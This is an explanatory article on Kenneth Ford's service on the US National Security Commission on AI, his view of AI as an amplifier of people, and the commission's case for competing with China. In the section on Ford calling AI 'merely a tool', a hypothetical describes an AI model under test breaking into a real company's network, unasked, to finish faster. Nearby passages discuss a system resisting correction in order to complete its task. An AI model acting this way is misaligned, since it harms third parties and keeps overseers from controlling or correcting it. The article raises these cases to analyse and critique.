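# Kenneth Ford on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

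## The commission and Ford's part in it

Kenneth Ford (born 1955) is an American computer scientist and the founder of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a non-profit research institute in Pensacola, Florida. From 2019 to 2021 he was one of 15 members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary federal body that advised Congress and the president on AI and American defence. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. In its 756-page final report of March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not ready to compete with China in AI. It did not endorse a ban on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Ford himself argues that AI should amplify people. It is hard to establish how much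 of the final report reflects his views, because little of his work on the commission is public.

Ford took his doctorate at Tulane University in 1988 and started IHMC with a colleague, Alberto Cañas, in 1990. In January 1997 NASA asked him to set up and direct a centre for information technology at its Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. He returned to Florida in 1999 and went on to hold many advisory posts. NSCAI's *Commissioner Bios*, an appendix to the final report, lists the National Science Board, the Air Force's science advisory board, the Defense Science Board and the chairmanship of the NASA Advisory Council from 2008 to 2011. These posts made him familiar with government panels, and especially with the defence establishment. He led IHMC until January 2025.

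### Mandate and members

Congress created the commission in section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, which became law on 13 August 2018. Representative Elise Stefanik, who had introduced the legislation behind it, wanted a body to "identify our country's AI priorities and make actionable recommendations". In talking points, the commission's staff described the goal as keeping the country ahead of "near-peer competitors". Both quotations are from organisational papers that NSCAI (2020) later released.

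The law told the members to consider "the methods and means necessary to advance" AI for national security and defence. It went on to name nine subjects:

- American competitiveness in AI
- keeping a technological advantage
- international cooperation and foreign investment
- research funding
- workforce and education
- the risks of military AI, including escalation and the law of armed conflict
- ethics
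- data standards and data sharing
- ways of managing the technology as it changes

Congress included risk and ethics in the commission's work from the start. But most of the list concerned how the United States could gain and keep a lead in AI, and Congress did not ask the members whether the country should speed up its development.

Two cabinet secretaries and the leading Republican and Democrat on each of six congressional committees chose the commission's members. The table follows NSCAI's published list, except in Ford's row.

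| Member | Position around 2019 | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Former chief executive, Google | House Armed Services, Republican |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | Former deputy secretary of defence | Senate Armed Services, Democrat |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive, Oracle | House Intelligence, Republican |
| Steve Chien | Head of the AI group, Jet Propulsion Laboratory | House Intelligence, Democrat |
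| Mignon Clyburn | Former federal communications commissioner | House Energy and Commerce, Democrat |
| Chris Darby | Chief executive, In-Q-Tel | Senate Intelligence, Democrat |
| Kenneth Ford | Chief executive, IHMC | Senate Commerce, Democrat (Bill Nelson) |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University | Senate Commerce, Republican |
| Eric Horvitz | Director, Microsoft Research Labs | House Armed Services, Democrat |
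| Andy Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services | House Energy and Commerce, Republican |
| Gilman Louie | Partner, Alsop Louie Partners | Secretary of Commerce |
| William Mark | Head of computing research, SRI International | Secretary of Defense |
| Jason Matheny | Director, Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Senate Intelligence, Republican |
| Katharina McFarland | Former assistant secretary of defence for acquisition | Senate Armed Services, Republican |
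| Andrew Moore | Head of Google Cloud AI | Secretary of Defense |

Ford is the only one of the 15 commissioners whom the commission's list credits to a committee without naming a politician. Inside Defense, a trade news outlet, reported that Senator Bill Nelson of Florida appointed him. Nelson was the Commerce Committee's ranking Democrat until he lost his seat in the November 2018 election. LittleSis, an online database of influential people, also names Nelson, in wording that looks copied from an earlier page by the commission. The pattern of nominations supports this too. The other five committees each supplied one Republican and one Democratic nomination, and John Thune, the Republican who chaired Senate Commerce, had chosen Griffiths, which left one seat for Nelson.

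Ford described the commission's members to his local public radio station in February 2019, before the group had met. In WUWF's *National A. I. Commission Taps Local Tech Leader*, he counted "three or four people like myself that are academic AI researcher types", four or five senior business leaders, and about as many people with long experience of government policy. The description is fair, but Horvitz and Moore are hard to place in it because they were respected scientists who worked for companies with a large stake in AI. Five of the 15 commissioners (Horvitz, Moore, Schmidt, Catz and Jassy) worked for, or had once run, Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle.

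The members also brought different worries about AI to the commission. Matheny had worked on threats to human survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Ford told WUWF that public concern about "machines run amok" sometimes came from science fiction, and that the real issue was the ethics of the people who deploy the machines.

### From a late start to the final report

The commission was behind schedule before it began. Ford said with a chuckle that Congress expected a report 90 days from the start date, "which was probably 89 days ago". A government shutdown had delayed it by more than a month. Scheduling was also difficult, with members as busy as "the founder of Google" (evidently Schmidt, who ran the company but did not found it). Ford expected the first report to be a placeholder, with "more profound reports" later.

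The commission's members first met on 11 March 2019 in Arlington, Virginia. According to a draft of the initial report released by NSCAI (2020), they heard from three members of Congress, the Defense and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. By late April the executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, was already asking Congress for five more months, to March 2021, and gave the government shutdown as one reason. According to the memos collected as Bajraktari's *Status Update* (2020), the initial report went to Congress on 31 July 2019. Congressional staff responded politely and said they were eager for recommendations.

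NSCAI's *Plenary Session #2, May 20, 2019* (2020) summarizes a meeting in Cupertino, California, where the members settled how they would work. They would assess the field, develop early recommendations, then refine those while building support for them. The summary also describes the commission's structure of four working groups and special projects on public-private partnerships, responsible use of AI, and data. A fifth group, on AI for citizens and the economy, met once before becoming the partnerships project. C4ISRNET's *National security commission will offer big AI report in 2021* (2019) lists the working group chairs as Moore for research, Catz for national security applications, Griffiths for workforce, and Matheny for international competition and cooperation.

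The commission published an interim report on 4 November 2019. According to CNAS's *Artificial Intel* (2019), it had organised its advice into five lines of effort, including research spending, military and intelligence uses of AI, and the recruitment of talent. In 2020 the commission began issuing recommendations quarterly so that Congress could act on some of them before its work ended, and it published a second interim report that October. It released a draft of the final report in January 2021, approved the final version on 1 March, and ceased to exist that October.

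### The lawsuit that opened the records

All of this went on in private for more than a year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group in Washington, counted five full meetings between March 2019 and January 2020, none of them open to the public or announced in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. EPIC says in its account of the case, *EPIC v. AI Commission*, that it first requested records from the Defense Department in February 2019. It asked the commission for records in September 2019 and sued later that month.

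The case concerned two laws. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release existing records on request. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, admit the public and publish their papers as they go. Judge Trevor McFadden refused EPIC an emergency order in October 2019, but ruled on 3 December that the commission was an "agency" and had to comply with FOIA. The commission then argued that a body subject to FOIA could not also be subject to FACA. McFadden rejected this on 1 June 2020. "No rule of law forced Congress to choose just one," he wrote, as quoted by Law & Crime. The commission would have to open its meetings as well as release existing records.

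The commission held its first public meeting under the ruling by live stream on 20 July 2020. The old records came out in 14 batches between January 2020 and February 2021 and are the main source for what individual members did in 2019.

The released records have large gaps. In a letter about the April 2020 batch, NSCAI (2020) said it was withholding 24 records, totaling 232 pages, in full. In many of the pages it did release, officials blacked out the substance of the discussion and left details such as the date, the room and the lunch break. EPIC's catalogue of the releases has separate sets of emails from Catz, Horvitz, Jassy, Moore and Schmidt, but no set from Ford.

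### Ford in the working papers

Bajraktari's memos from April to August 2019 consistently list Ford in Working Group 2, on national security applications of AI, with Catz, McFarland, Jassy and Chien. The group's task was to find concrete changes to organisation, purchasing and funding that could keep the United States ahead in using AI for defence and intelligence. At the May meeting in Cupertino, the commissioners also assigned it the question of lethal autonomous weapons, the most contested subject the commission handled.

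It is unclear whether Ford attended the group's first meeting, held on 26 April 2019 at the offices of MITRE, a research contractor, in McLean, Virginia. A week later he received the draft summary in an email thanking everyone for taking part. But Catz replied to the same list and invited "any of the commissioners who weren't there" to comment, so being on the list does not prove that he attended. The emails are in Catz and Gable's *AI Commission* (2020), a file of Catz's correspondence. They also support Ford's complaint about diaries. In late May Jassy's office wrote to Catz, Ford, Chien and McFarland to ask for a new date for the group's 11 June meeting. Catz called the first two alternatives a "non-starter" and ruled out the third as well. The emails do not show whether Ford went.

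The best evidence concerns 9 September 2019, when the group spent a day at the Pentagon. NSCAI's *Preparing Our National Security Workforce for an AI Future* (2020), a collection of papers from several groups, includes the agenda, which listed briefings from the Joint Staff and each of the armed services. Another collection, NSCAI's *Working Group on Maintaining Global Leadership in AI Research* (2019), includes the staff's summary, which lists Catz, McFarland and Chien as present and Jassy as joining by secure video, but does not list Ford.

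That probably means he was absent, since the staff noted even a remote participant and a stand-in for Jassy. It is not quite certain, because the summary is a draft and also omits Work. The agenda listed Work as the day's first speaker, on the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy, his plan for restoring America's military edge through technology, and the commissioners did receive a briefing on that subject.

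The group concluded that day that the armed forces and intelligence agencies had to adopt AI "at scale", and that the purchasing system was too slow and too averse to risk. The members also proposed that, as a minimum for adoption, an AI system should be able to decide or respond faster than a person and just as accurately, with adequate assurances of safety and reliability. The attendance list is a good reason not to attribute these views to Ford, although they came from his group and he was one of its specialists in AI.

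Ford had other ways to contribute. In August 2019 the staff sent all 15 members a draft list of "framework beliefs", statements of what the commission took to be true, and asked for comments by 1 September. The released memos include a reply from Jassy, with comments attached, but none from Ford, though he may have written directly in the shared document, as the staff had suggested. The staff also planned to circulate a draft of the interim report after the September meeting and hold a call about it, which would give every member another chance to contribute.

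Ford was also not prominent in the commission's public appearances. Schmidt, Work, Clyburn and Griffiths represented it at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives. Clyburn and Griffiths were there for the work on ethics and the workforce, neither of which Ford's group had handled.

### What a vote can show

The members unanimously approved all 35 of that quarter's recommendations at the live-streamed meeting in July 2020, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). The recommendations included research funding, a digital service academy, a new State Department bureau, and the ethical use of AI. The article quotes Griffiths and Clyburn but does not mention Ford.

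A vote like that is evidence that no participant objected strongly enough to oppose the package, but it is much weaker evidence of what members thought about any single item. A member who cared about research money but doubted the case for the new bureau had good reason to vote yes, as did a member with no opinion on the bureau. Commissions also work towards agreement because Congress finds divided advice easier to ignore, and members tend to raise objections during drafting, when the public rarely sees them.

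The same caution applies even more to the final report, which covers far more ground. Ford served until the end and his biography is in the report's appendix, so it is reasonable to infer that he could accept the report as a whole. Attributing to him a particular sentence about China, or the decision not to seek a ban on autonomous weapons, would require a statement from him on that point.

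## Ford's view of AI as an amplifier of people, and how far the report shares it

Ford's fullest statement of his view of AI appeared more than three years before the commission first met. In *Cognitive Orthoses*, Ford, Hayes and colleagues (2015) argued that applied AI should extend what people can do instead of imitating them. His three co-authors, Patrick Hayes, Clark Glymour and James Allen, all worked at IHMC, so the article gives the institute's outlook as well as his own. But he had made many of the same points on his own a few months earlier, often in identical words, in a Silicon Republic interview, *Fears of AI run amok just like fears of first human flight* (2015).

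### Eyeglasses for the mind

The article's main example is a pair of glasses, which improve a person's sight without working like an eye and "would never pass a Turing test for being an eye". (Alan Turing's test is whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.) Ford and his co-authors wanted AI to do for thought what glasses do for sight. They called such a system a cognitive orthosis, a device that corrects or amplifies an ability a person already has, as distinct from a cognitive prosthesis, which replaces an ability the person lacks. They thought the idea was very old, since writing already let people store information outside their heads. They also saw an obvious use for it in helping older people whose memory and reasoning had declined.

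The line between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest, because whether a device amplifies or replaces an ability depends on the user and can change with time. The article calls the abacus an "arithmetical prosthesis", though plenty of people who used one could already do sums. A driver who follows satellite directions for ten years may lose a sense of direction that the device at first only supplemented. This is a problem for the idea of AI as an amplifier, because much of that idea's appeal is that the person stays competent enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

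According to Ford and colleagues, the performance of such a device depends more on how well it fits its user than on any other characteristic. Some devices can fit almost everyone because they depend on traits that most people share ("species fit"). Others, such as glasses, must be fitted to each person ("individual fit"). Designers therefore have to study the user as closely as the machine, and Ford and his colleagues wanted psychologists, neuroscientists, physicians and social scientists to work on AI alongside computer scientists. The core of human-centred AI is to treat the person and the machine as one system and judge the result by what the two achieve together.

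Comparing machines with people is therefore a poor way to measure progress. The paper compares it to complaining that aircraft do not land in trees. Beyond useful devices, the paper sets AI the scientific goal of explaining mental ability in general, with human minds as only one example. It treats the pursuit of an artificial person as a distraction from both the science and the applications.

Not all of IHMC's own projects followed this pattern. The institute had just taken second place in a 2015 robotics contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Silicon Republic reported that the institute's robot, Running Man, drove a car, walked over debris, cut a hole in a wall and turned a valve, with little help from its handlers. Ford could fairly answer that a machine sent into a damaged building has to cope with doors and valves designed for people. Still, the robot did a person's job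 in that person's place, which is hard to call amplification unless what it amplifies is the whole rescue team.

### Birds and aircraft

Ford's main historical argument compares AI with flight. For a long time, would-be inventors tried to copy birds and argued about feathers and flapping. The Wright brothers also watched birds closely, but they asked about lift, thrust, stability and the physics of turning. Ford and his colleagues concluded that imitation had misdirected AI in the same way.

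They also compared AI's critics with those of flight. While the Wrights were already flying, the president of the American National Academy of Sciences was among those who called it impossible. By the 1920s nobody could say that, and authors and lobbyists argued instead that flight was too dangerous and governments should ban it. According to the article, AI had met the same objections in the same order, first "you can't do it" and then "you shouldn't do it".

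Ford was still using the comparison in January 2018, when he lectured in Ocala and Pensacola. The announcement *Video of Ken Ford's lecture on AI now available* contrasts him with Elon Musk, who had urged American governors to pass laws before robots "start going down the street killing people". Ford was more positive and preferred to call AI "amplified intelligence".

The point about birds was a reasonable reading of AI's history in 2015, but it has aged badly. The most capable systems of the following decade, large language models, learned first by predicting text that people had written, which is imitation on an enormous scale. Ford could say that they resemble aircraft more than artificial birds, because they do not copy the workings of a brain in any detail. But he also advised against taking human behaviour as the target, and for these systems that approach proved very productive.

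The point about critics is weaker, because the order in which objections appear does not affect whether the second one is true. There is more reason to worry about a technology's dangers once it proves possible. The article's parallels include vaccination, where the fears were mostly wrong, but also "splitting the atom", where they were not. Flight is a mixed case. The article does not name the books or lobbyists it refers to, but anyone in the 1920s who feared air power had a point, as bombers killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the Second World War.

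Civil aviation did become very safe, which is the part of the analogy that best supports Ford. A ban would have been a serious mistake. But governments and engineers made flying safe by taking the danger seriously. In the United States, the Air Commerce Act of 1926 introduced licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft, and required the government to investigate accidents and publish their causes. This history supports regulation and patient study of failures at least as well as it supports confidence.

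An aircraft also has no goals, so even when it fails it does not work against the pilot. Many people who worry about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, are thinking of systems that choose their own steps towards an objective. Flight offers no precedent for such systems. It also does not show that people could learn from loss-of-control accidents as they learned from crashes, because people could try again after any single crash. The analogy holds only if AI accidents would be similarly limited, which is the main point in dispute.

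### Machines that are "too human"

In reply to the worry about goals, Ford told Silicon Republic that runaway machines in fiction tend to be dangerous because they are too much like people, and seldom because they are intelligent. His example was HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL came from the old ambition to build an artificial person, and Ford joked that there are already simpler and cheaper ways to make people. On this view, researchers who build amplifiers will not produce a machine like HAL.

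A story cannot settle what real machines would do, and Ford would presumably agree, since he complained that science fiction drives public fear. The reasoning also has a gap, because a system might resist correction without the vanity, jealousy and self-love that make HAL seem human. It might resist simply because correction would stop it from finishing a task, much as a chess program defends its king because losing the king loses the game, without any fear of death.

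The contents page of AI Magazine's *Vol. 36 No. 4* (2015) lists an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI immediately before Ford's article. The letter called for research to make AI systems reliable and good for society as they became more capable. It was awkward for Ford's article because none of the ten people who wrote it thought AI impossible or knew it only from films. They included Eric Horvitz, later Ford's fellow commissioner; Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook; and Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of the AI company DeepMind.

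Ford and colleagues attributed the fear of AI to "pundits" and "futurist thinkers", but the letter shows that some leading researchers also thought safety needed deliberate work. The letter was moderate and did not ask anyone to stop building AI, so Ford could have accepted most of it.

His best reply would be that human-centred AI is a safety programme. If designers fit a system closely to its users, keep the users involved and measure the joint result, people are likely to notice errors early and correct them. Money spent on a distant "computational Golem", as the article called it, would be better spent on this. The reply is good advice about what to build, but a much weaker forecast of what companies will build. In 2015 Ford said that AI researchers were "not engaged in an effort to imitate human abilities", but DeepMind's founders had set up their company to pursue general intelligence.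 His argument gives no reason to expect companies to build only amplifiers when there is money and prestige in building something more independent.

### "Merely a tool"

By the time he joined the commission, Ford was talking more about responsibility. In the WUWF interview of February 2019, he said that AI "could be seriously misused", but he called it "merely a tool" and placed the ethics with the people who deploy it. He thought that talking about a machine's ethics let people avoid responsibility for what they did with it. He also pointed out that AI already managed car transmissions and internet routers, where hardly anyone thought about it.

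Ford's view of AI as an amplifier of people combines a moral claim, that people are responsible for what their machines do, with a prediction that what a machine does will depend mainly on the intentions of whoever deploys it. A hypothetical case shows the difference between them.

Suppose a laboratory tests how well an AI model can find weaknesses in software. The testers mean it to work only on a practice network. But the model can finish sooner by breaking into a real company's computers, and it does, though nobody asked for or wanted that.

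Ford's moral claim still holds in this case. People trained the model, and people decided to run the test and left a real network within its reach, so they are responsible. The prediction fails, because the testers' intentions did not determine what the model did. Testing is needed to find out how often real systems would behave like this, and calling them tools does not answer that question. It is also not enough to say that ethics belongs in humans. If a system can choose a harmful method that nobody asked for, responsible people have to work on how the system itself behaves, which looks a lot like the "ethics of the machine" that Ford regarded as an evasion.

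In 2015 Ford had already said that computers would become "amplifiers and teammates", and a teammate is more than a tool. As a commissioner, he gave a podcast interview to Eye on A.I. titled *Turning AI from a Tool to a Teammate with Ken Ford*. Its description presents that change as a goal and adds that he wanted to free AI work from government bureaucracy so that the country could compete with "nimbler countries such as China". The description is in the programme's words, not Ford's, but it is the clearest link between his long-standing ideas and the commission's work. People rely on a teammate to act sensibly when they are not watching, which they don't ask of glasses, so they need some way to find out whether it will.

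### Teaming in the final report

The commission took up that question in chapter 7 of the final report. NSCAI's summary of the chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, says that leaders and operators will not use systems that behave unpredictably, and that how much confidence they need depends on the circumstances. The commission took the term "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard, which requires stronger grounds for trusting a system the more heavily people depend on it.

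The commission came very close to Ford's view on human-machine teaming, one of the chapter's five subjects. It wanted systems that "augment and complement human understanding and decision-making" so that people and AI could contribute different strengths. It warned that people trust machines too much in some settings and too little in others. It also listed practical problems: how to measure the performance of a team of people and machines, how to inform operators without overloading them, and how each side can tell when to hand over control. Ford would call most of these matters of fit. The commission proposed a long-term research programme in the national security laboratories, with tests on the people who would use the systems.

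Other parts of the report used similar language. HFES is the professional society for human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Its *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) Releases Final Report and Recommendations* (2021) highlighted the commission's call for research on "delegated authority, observability, predictability, directability, and trust". It also quoted draft legislation that would have the Pentagon consider "human-centric approaches to user interface, human-machine teaming, and workflow integration" when planning new technology.

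These passages may reflect Ford's influence, but there are other possible explanations. HFES had campaigned for the commission's creation and had pressed Congress and federal agencies on human factors several times. Steve Chien, a commissioner in Ford's working group, spoke publicly for these ideas; MeriTalk's *Feds Offer Recommendations on Scaling AI* quotes him calling teaming "a very critical point". Horvitz's interest in robust AI went back at least to the open letter. The passages show that Ford's approach had support on the commission, but not that he wrote or proposed them.

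The commission also departed from Ford's view in several places. NSCAI told agencies to set performance standards for machines "as compared with humans", the kind of comparison Ford and his co-authors had mocked, although his own working group's proposed minimum for adopting a system had also compared it with a person. The comparison is reasonable when an agency is deciding whether to hand a task to a machine. It makes less sense when the machine is meant to improve a person's work, because a machine that is worse than an expert at a task may still help the expert do it better.

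Ford and the commission also described AI differently, though both called it a tool. The introduction to NSCAI's *The Final Report* calls AI technologies "the most powerful tools in generations". But the introduction to NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), the version from that January, emphasises how these tools differ from older ones. Computers would increasingly act on parameters that no person had explicitly programmed, and people would have to decide which choices to delegate to them. The commission compared AI with electricity, which reorganised whole societies, while Ford had used flight mainly to show that alarm tends to pass.

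The idea of AI as an amplifier of people is hardest to apply to war. The draft argued that no human operator could defend against machines "making thousands of maneuvers per second", and it predicted that future wars would "pit algorithm against algorithm". AI would still help people by defending them, but at that speed a person cannot check each action, so human judgment has to go into the design, the testing and the decision to switch the system on.

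### What safety groups asked for

Organisations outside the commission raised more serious worries than Ford's. In September 2020, three that work on catastrophic risks, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, answered the commission's request for comments with *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). They agreed that the United States should try to keep its lead in AI, but feared that the effort would lead it to field systems too early. They objected in particular to a line in the interim report, "we must not allow technical hurdles to serve as excuses for inaction".

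The table sets some of their requests beside the closest recommendations in the commission's summary of chapter 7.

| Request from the three groups | Closest recommendation in the chapter summary |
|---|---|
| More federal money for research on AI safety and ethics | More federal research on security, robustness and interpretability |
| Tests that cover unlikely but catastrophic failures | An entirely new kind of testing, with "aggressive stress testing" and designs that limit the damage when a system fails |
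| Pentagon incentives that put safety before speed | A senior official for responsible AI in each military service and key department |
| Outside review of the testing process | Audits, and a review mechanism for the most sensitive or high-risk systems |
| Briefings twice a year from experts on AI ethics | A standing body of experts to advise agencies "as needed" |
| Particular attention to artificial general intelligence in government forecasts | None |

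The overlap is considerable, but not all of it is due to the groups. For example, the commission had proposed an expert body months earlier, and the groups were endorsing that proposal. On speed, the commission kept its position but softened its tone. The January 2021 draft advised the government to "be quick, but don't hurry", a saying of the basketball coach John Wooden, and also warned that delay would push "all of the risk onto the next generation". The approved version was no less urgent. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* says that the country "must act now to field AI systems". Competition with China was the main reason for this urgency.

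The last row concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The three groups wrote that its possible arrival "in coming years or decades" deserved attention because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty". The commission mentioned neither AGI nor loss of control in its chapter summary. This suggests that the members did not count them among the main obstacles to trusting AI, but it does not prove that the commission ignored them, because the chapter is one of 16 and covers systems that agencies might soon use. The members were more concerned about systems that were "narrow and brittle", in the draft's words.

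The commission and Ford were close on this point, but for different reasons. Ford doubted that the fear was justified, while the commission mostly wrote about nearer problems. Some of its remedies would also be useful against the distant one. It asked agencies to monitor systems while they run and to be able to "catch and fix critical flaws" in time to prevent disasters. People who worry about losing control of much more capable machines want similar safeguards.

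### Ford since ChatGPT

Ford published his detailed arguments before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He has since discussed the subject mainly on STEM-Talk, the IHMC podcast he co-hosts. In *Episode 159* (2023), a listener asked whether he agreed with the open letter urging AI laboratories to pause development, and whether the laboratories would do so without regulation. In later episodes, listeners asked about progress in generative AI (*Episode 171*, 2024), rights for sentient AI (*Episode 184*, 2025) and the reliability of language models (*Episode 192*, 2026). The show notes give the questions but not Ford's answers, so they do not show whether he has changed his mind.

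Ford also gave an interview to Your Brain Explained, titled *Will AI Products Save Humanity or Destroy It?* Its description calls him IHMC's chief executive emeritus, which dates the interview to after he stepped down in January 2025. According to the description, he explains how AI differs from human intelligence and why AI products "might be lying to us more than we think". If that paraphrase is fair, he was by then warning about unreliable products as well as the misuse he had warned of in 2019.

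## The commission's case for competing with China

In NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners argued that a machine that can perceive, evaluate and act faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an advantage in any field, civilian or military. They thought China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within ten years if trends did not change. China's government was already using AI to watch and repress its own people, and other authoritarian governments could do the same. The commissioners also thought the American government was not organising itself or spending enough to win.

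The argument also depends on the premise that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages", which the members stated only briefly, in their conclusion. If that were false, a Chinese lead would matter much less, because American companies could catch up by copying. The members gave no evidence for this premise in their executive summary. In 2019 they had pointed out that the algorithms were public and the tools were spreading fast, which would make any lead hard to keep.

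The commission conceded in *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a summary of chapter 9, that the United States generally ranked ahead in the leading indexes of AI progress, but it thought the gap was closing quickly. It listed Chinese advances in language processing and facial recognition, Chinese investment in start-ups and a large body of respected research. It wrote that "none of this would concern us" on security grounds if China were not a single-party authoritarian state that threatened American interests. The case therefore depends heavily on what China's government would do with a lead. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work described the contest as one of values and called China's domestic use of AI "a chilling precedent".

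That contrast is fair but not clear-cut. The commission had noted in 2019 that at least 74 countries besides China were using AI for surveillance, including many liberal democracies.

### How the case hardened

The members sounded less certain in NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019). They already called China "our most serious strategic competitor" and noted its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but they also described American strengths at some length. About 80 per cent of foreigners who earned computer science doctorates in the United States stayed, and the country had more than 2,000 AI start-ups, twice as many as its nearest rival. The members suspected that people overstated the value of China's huge stock of data, since better algorithms would need less of it.

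The commission's members also discussed the "entanglement" of the two countries. American universities had trained many of China's best AI researchers and relied on Chinese nationals for their own research, while investors in each country funded companies in the other. The FBI's director said that nearly all of its 56 field offices had economic espionage cases that led back to China. But executives and academics warned that cutting ties would be costly, and that keeping American hardware out of China could speed up China's own development. The members did not choose between these positions or give dollar figures for their proposals.

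The commission gave its first figures the following spring, when NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* proposed doubling federal spending on AI research outside defence. In October 2020, NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* added 66 proposals. In it, Schmidt and Work made the much bolder claim that whoever won the competition in AI would be "positioned to win a much larger game". By March 2021 they were writing that the United States "must win".

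To show how fast AI was advancing, the October letter cited a program that wrote prose like a person's, an AI pilot that beat an experienced human in a simulated dogfight, and a system that shot down a cruise missile. These examples were good reasons to take AI more seriously, but they were poor evidence that China was catching up. The dogfight and the missile test were American military projects, and the writing program was evidently GPT-3, from the American company OpenAI.

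The commission's language about China hardened more than its policy on ties with the country. In its final report, the commission still rejected a complete break and proposed "targeted disentanglement" in sensitive sectors, along with a regular high-level dialogue on technology. The tone probably hardened in part because the members now had to use the report to persuade Congress to spend a great deal of money.

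### What the commission asked for

The commission objected that the White House had separate councils for national security, economics and science, and that only the president and vice president could settle disputes between them over technology. Limits on chip exports, for example, might protect a military advantage while depriving American chip companies of the Chinese sales they relied on. The commission proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council to weigh such choices and write a national technology strategy. The vice president would chair it and a new presidential assistant would run it from day to day. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* (2021), the detailed plan behind the chapter, includes a draft executive order.

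The commission asked Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) gives the baseline as $1 billion in fiscal 2020. Reaching $32 billion takes five doublings, so the first would have to come in fiscal 2022. According to MeriTalk's *NSCAI Proposes Doubling Annual AI R&D Funding*, the increase would have brought AI research funding close to federal spending on biomedical research.

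The commission proposed a new National Technology Foundation, with an eventual budget of $20 billion a year for AI and seven other fields, to help turn scientific results into working technology. It thought this stage cost more than basic science and needed funders who could tolerate failure. It also wanted 30 more university research institutes, at a cost of $600 million, and five-year awards of about $5.5 million each for leading researchers.

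The commission had some good evidence that research was short of money. In 2019 it found that the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science, would have to double its budget for basic AI research just to support the best proposals it received. That finding supports doubling the budget once or twice, but the case for multiplying it by 32 depended on much less certain judgements about how large the field should become.

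The national research infrastructure was meant to address a related problem, the cost of computing. Professors who could not afford to run large experiments were moving to companies, which left fewer to train students. The government would give researchers access to cloud computing, test beds and large open sets of training data. Schmidt said at a House hearing that month that the aim was for "more than the top five companies" to have the resources to innovate (House Armed Services Committee, *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

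Chips were the most urgent case. Schmidt and Work wrote that a single plant 110 miles across the water from China (in Taiwan) made the vast majority of the world's most advanced chips. The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China, where a generation is roughly one new manufacturing process that fits more circuitry onto a chip. Subsidies of perhaps $35 billion would bring several advanced manufacturers to the United States. Export controls, coordinated with allies, would make it harder for China to buy the machines it needed to catch up.

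The members wanted to recruit abroad as well as train more people at home. In chapter 10 of the final report, they proposed doubling the number of employment-based green cards and offering permanent residence to foreigners who earned doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at accredited American universities. They also proposed a tuition-free Digital Service Academy to train future government employees, who would have to spend five years in the civil service after graduating.

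The last deadline was for the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Work told the House hearing that this meant having the foundations to use AI widely, such as shared computing and data, faster purchasing, and technologists at every level. He wanted the Pentagon to spend $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025. With the $32 billion for civilian agencies, that makes the $40 billion that he and Schmidt called "a modest down payment". The commission left it to the Pentagon to set goals for measuring readiness.

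### Ford's complaint about bureaucracy

Ford's known contribution to this argument is the complaint about bureaucracy and "nimbler" countries that Eye on A.I. paraphrased. He also recorded an episode of the commission's podcast, *National Security Commission on AI*, listed as "Research and Development with Dr. Ken Ford" and dated 9 September 2020. Beyond that, he seems to have said nothing in public about the council, the chip subsidies or immigration. Schmidt, Work, Clyburn and Louie presented the final recommendations at the House hearing.

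The complaint was common among the members. Schmidt and Work wrote that the business leaders on the commission were the "most frustrated" by the government's slow progress. But China's speed has more than one cause. In 2019 the commission observed that authoritarian governments could field AI systems quickly partly because they lacked the legal and ethical safeguards that constrain democracies. The Pentagon can shorten a purchasing process without giving up those safeguards, but attacking bureaucracy in general does not settle which rules should go. The commission's remedy included a new council, foundation and academy, which Ford may have welcomed or seen as more bureaucracy.

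One of the commission's research priorities was helping people move from being an "operator" of AI systems to having a "teammate" relationship with them, which is close to the title of Ford's interview. He may have suggested the wording, but he could equally have picked it up from the commission's drafts.

### Objections to the race

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, objected to the whole approach. In the 1980s she had helped found a group of computer professionals who opposed automating the command of nuclear weapons. In an interview with Hendrix (2021) in *AI and National Security*, she questioned the assumptions that military dominance makes Americans safer and that dominance now depends on AI. The United States already spent as much on defence as the next ten countries together. She argued that people create arms races by describing them and then investing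 in response, and that the description makes a choice to spend look like a necessity. In her view, the commission never asked how both countries might de-escalate.

The commission argued that the competition already existed. In 2017, a year before Congress created the commission, China's government had published its plan to lead in AI, and American restraint would not have made it withdraw the plan. The members also proposed working with China on climate change and disaster relief, and using those talks to raise concerns about particular uses of technology.

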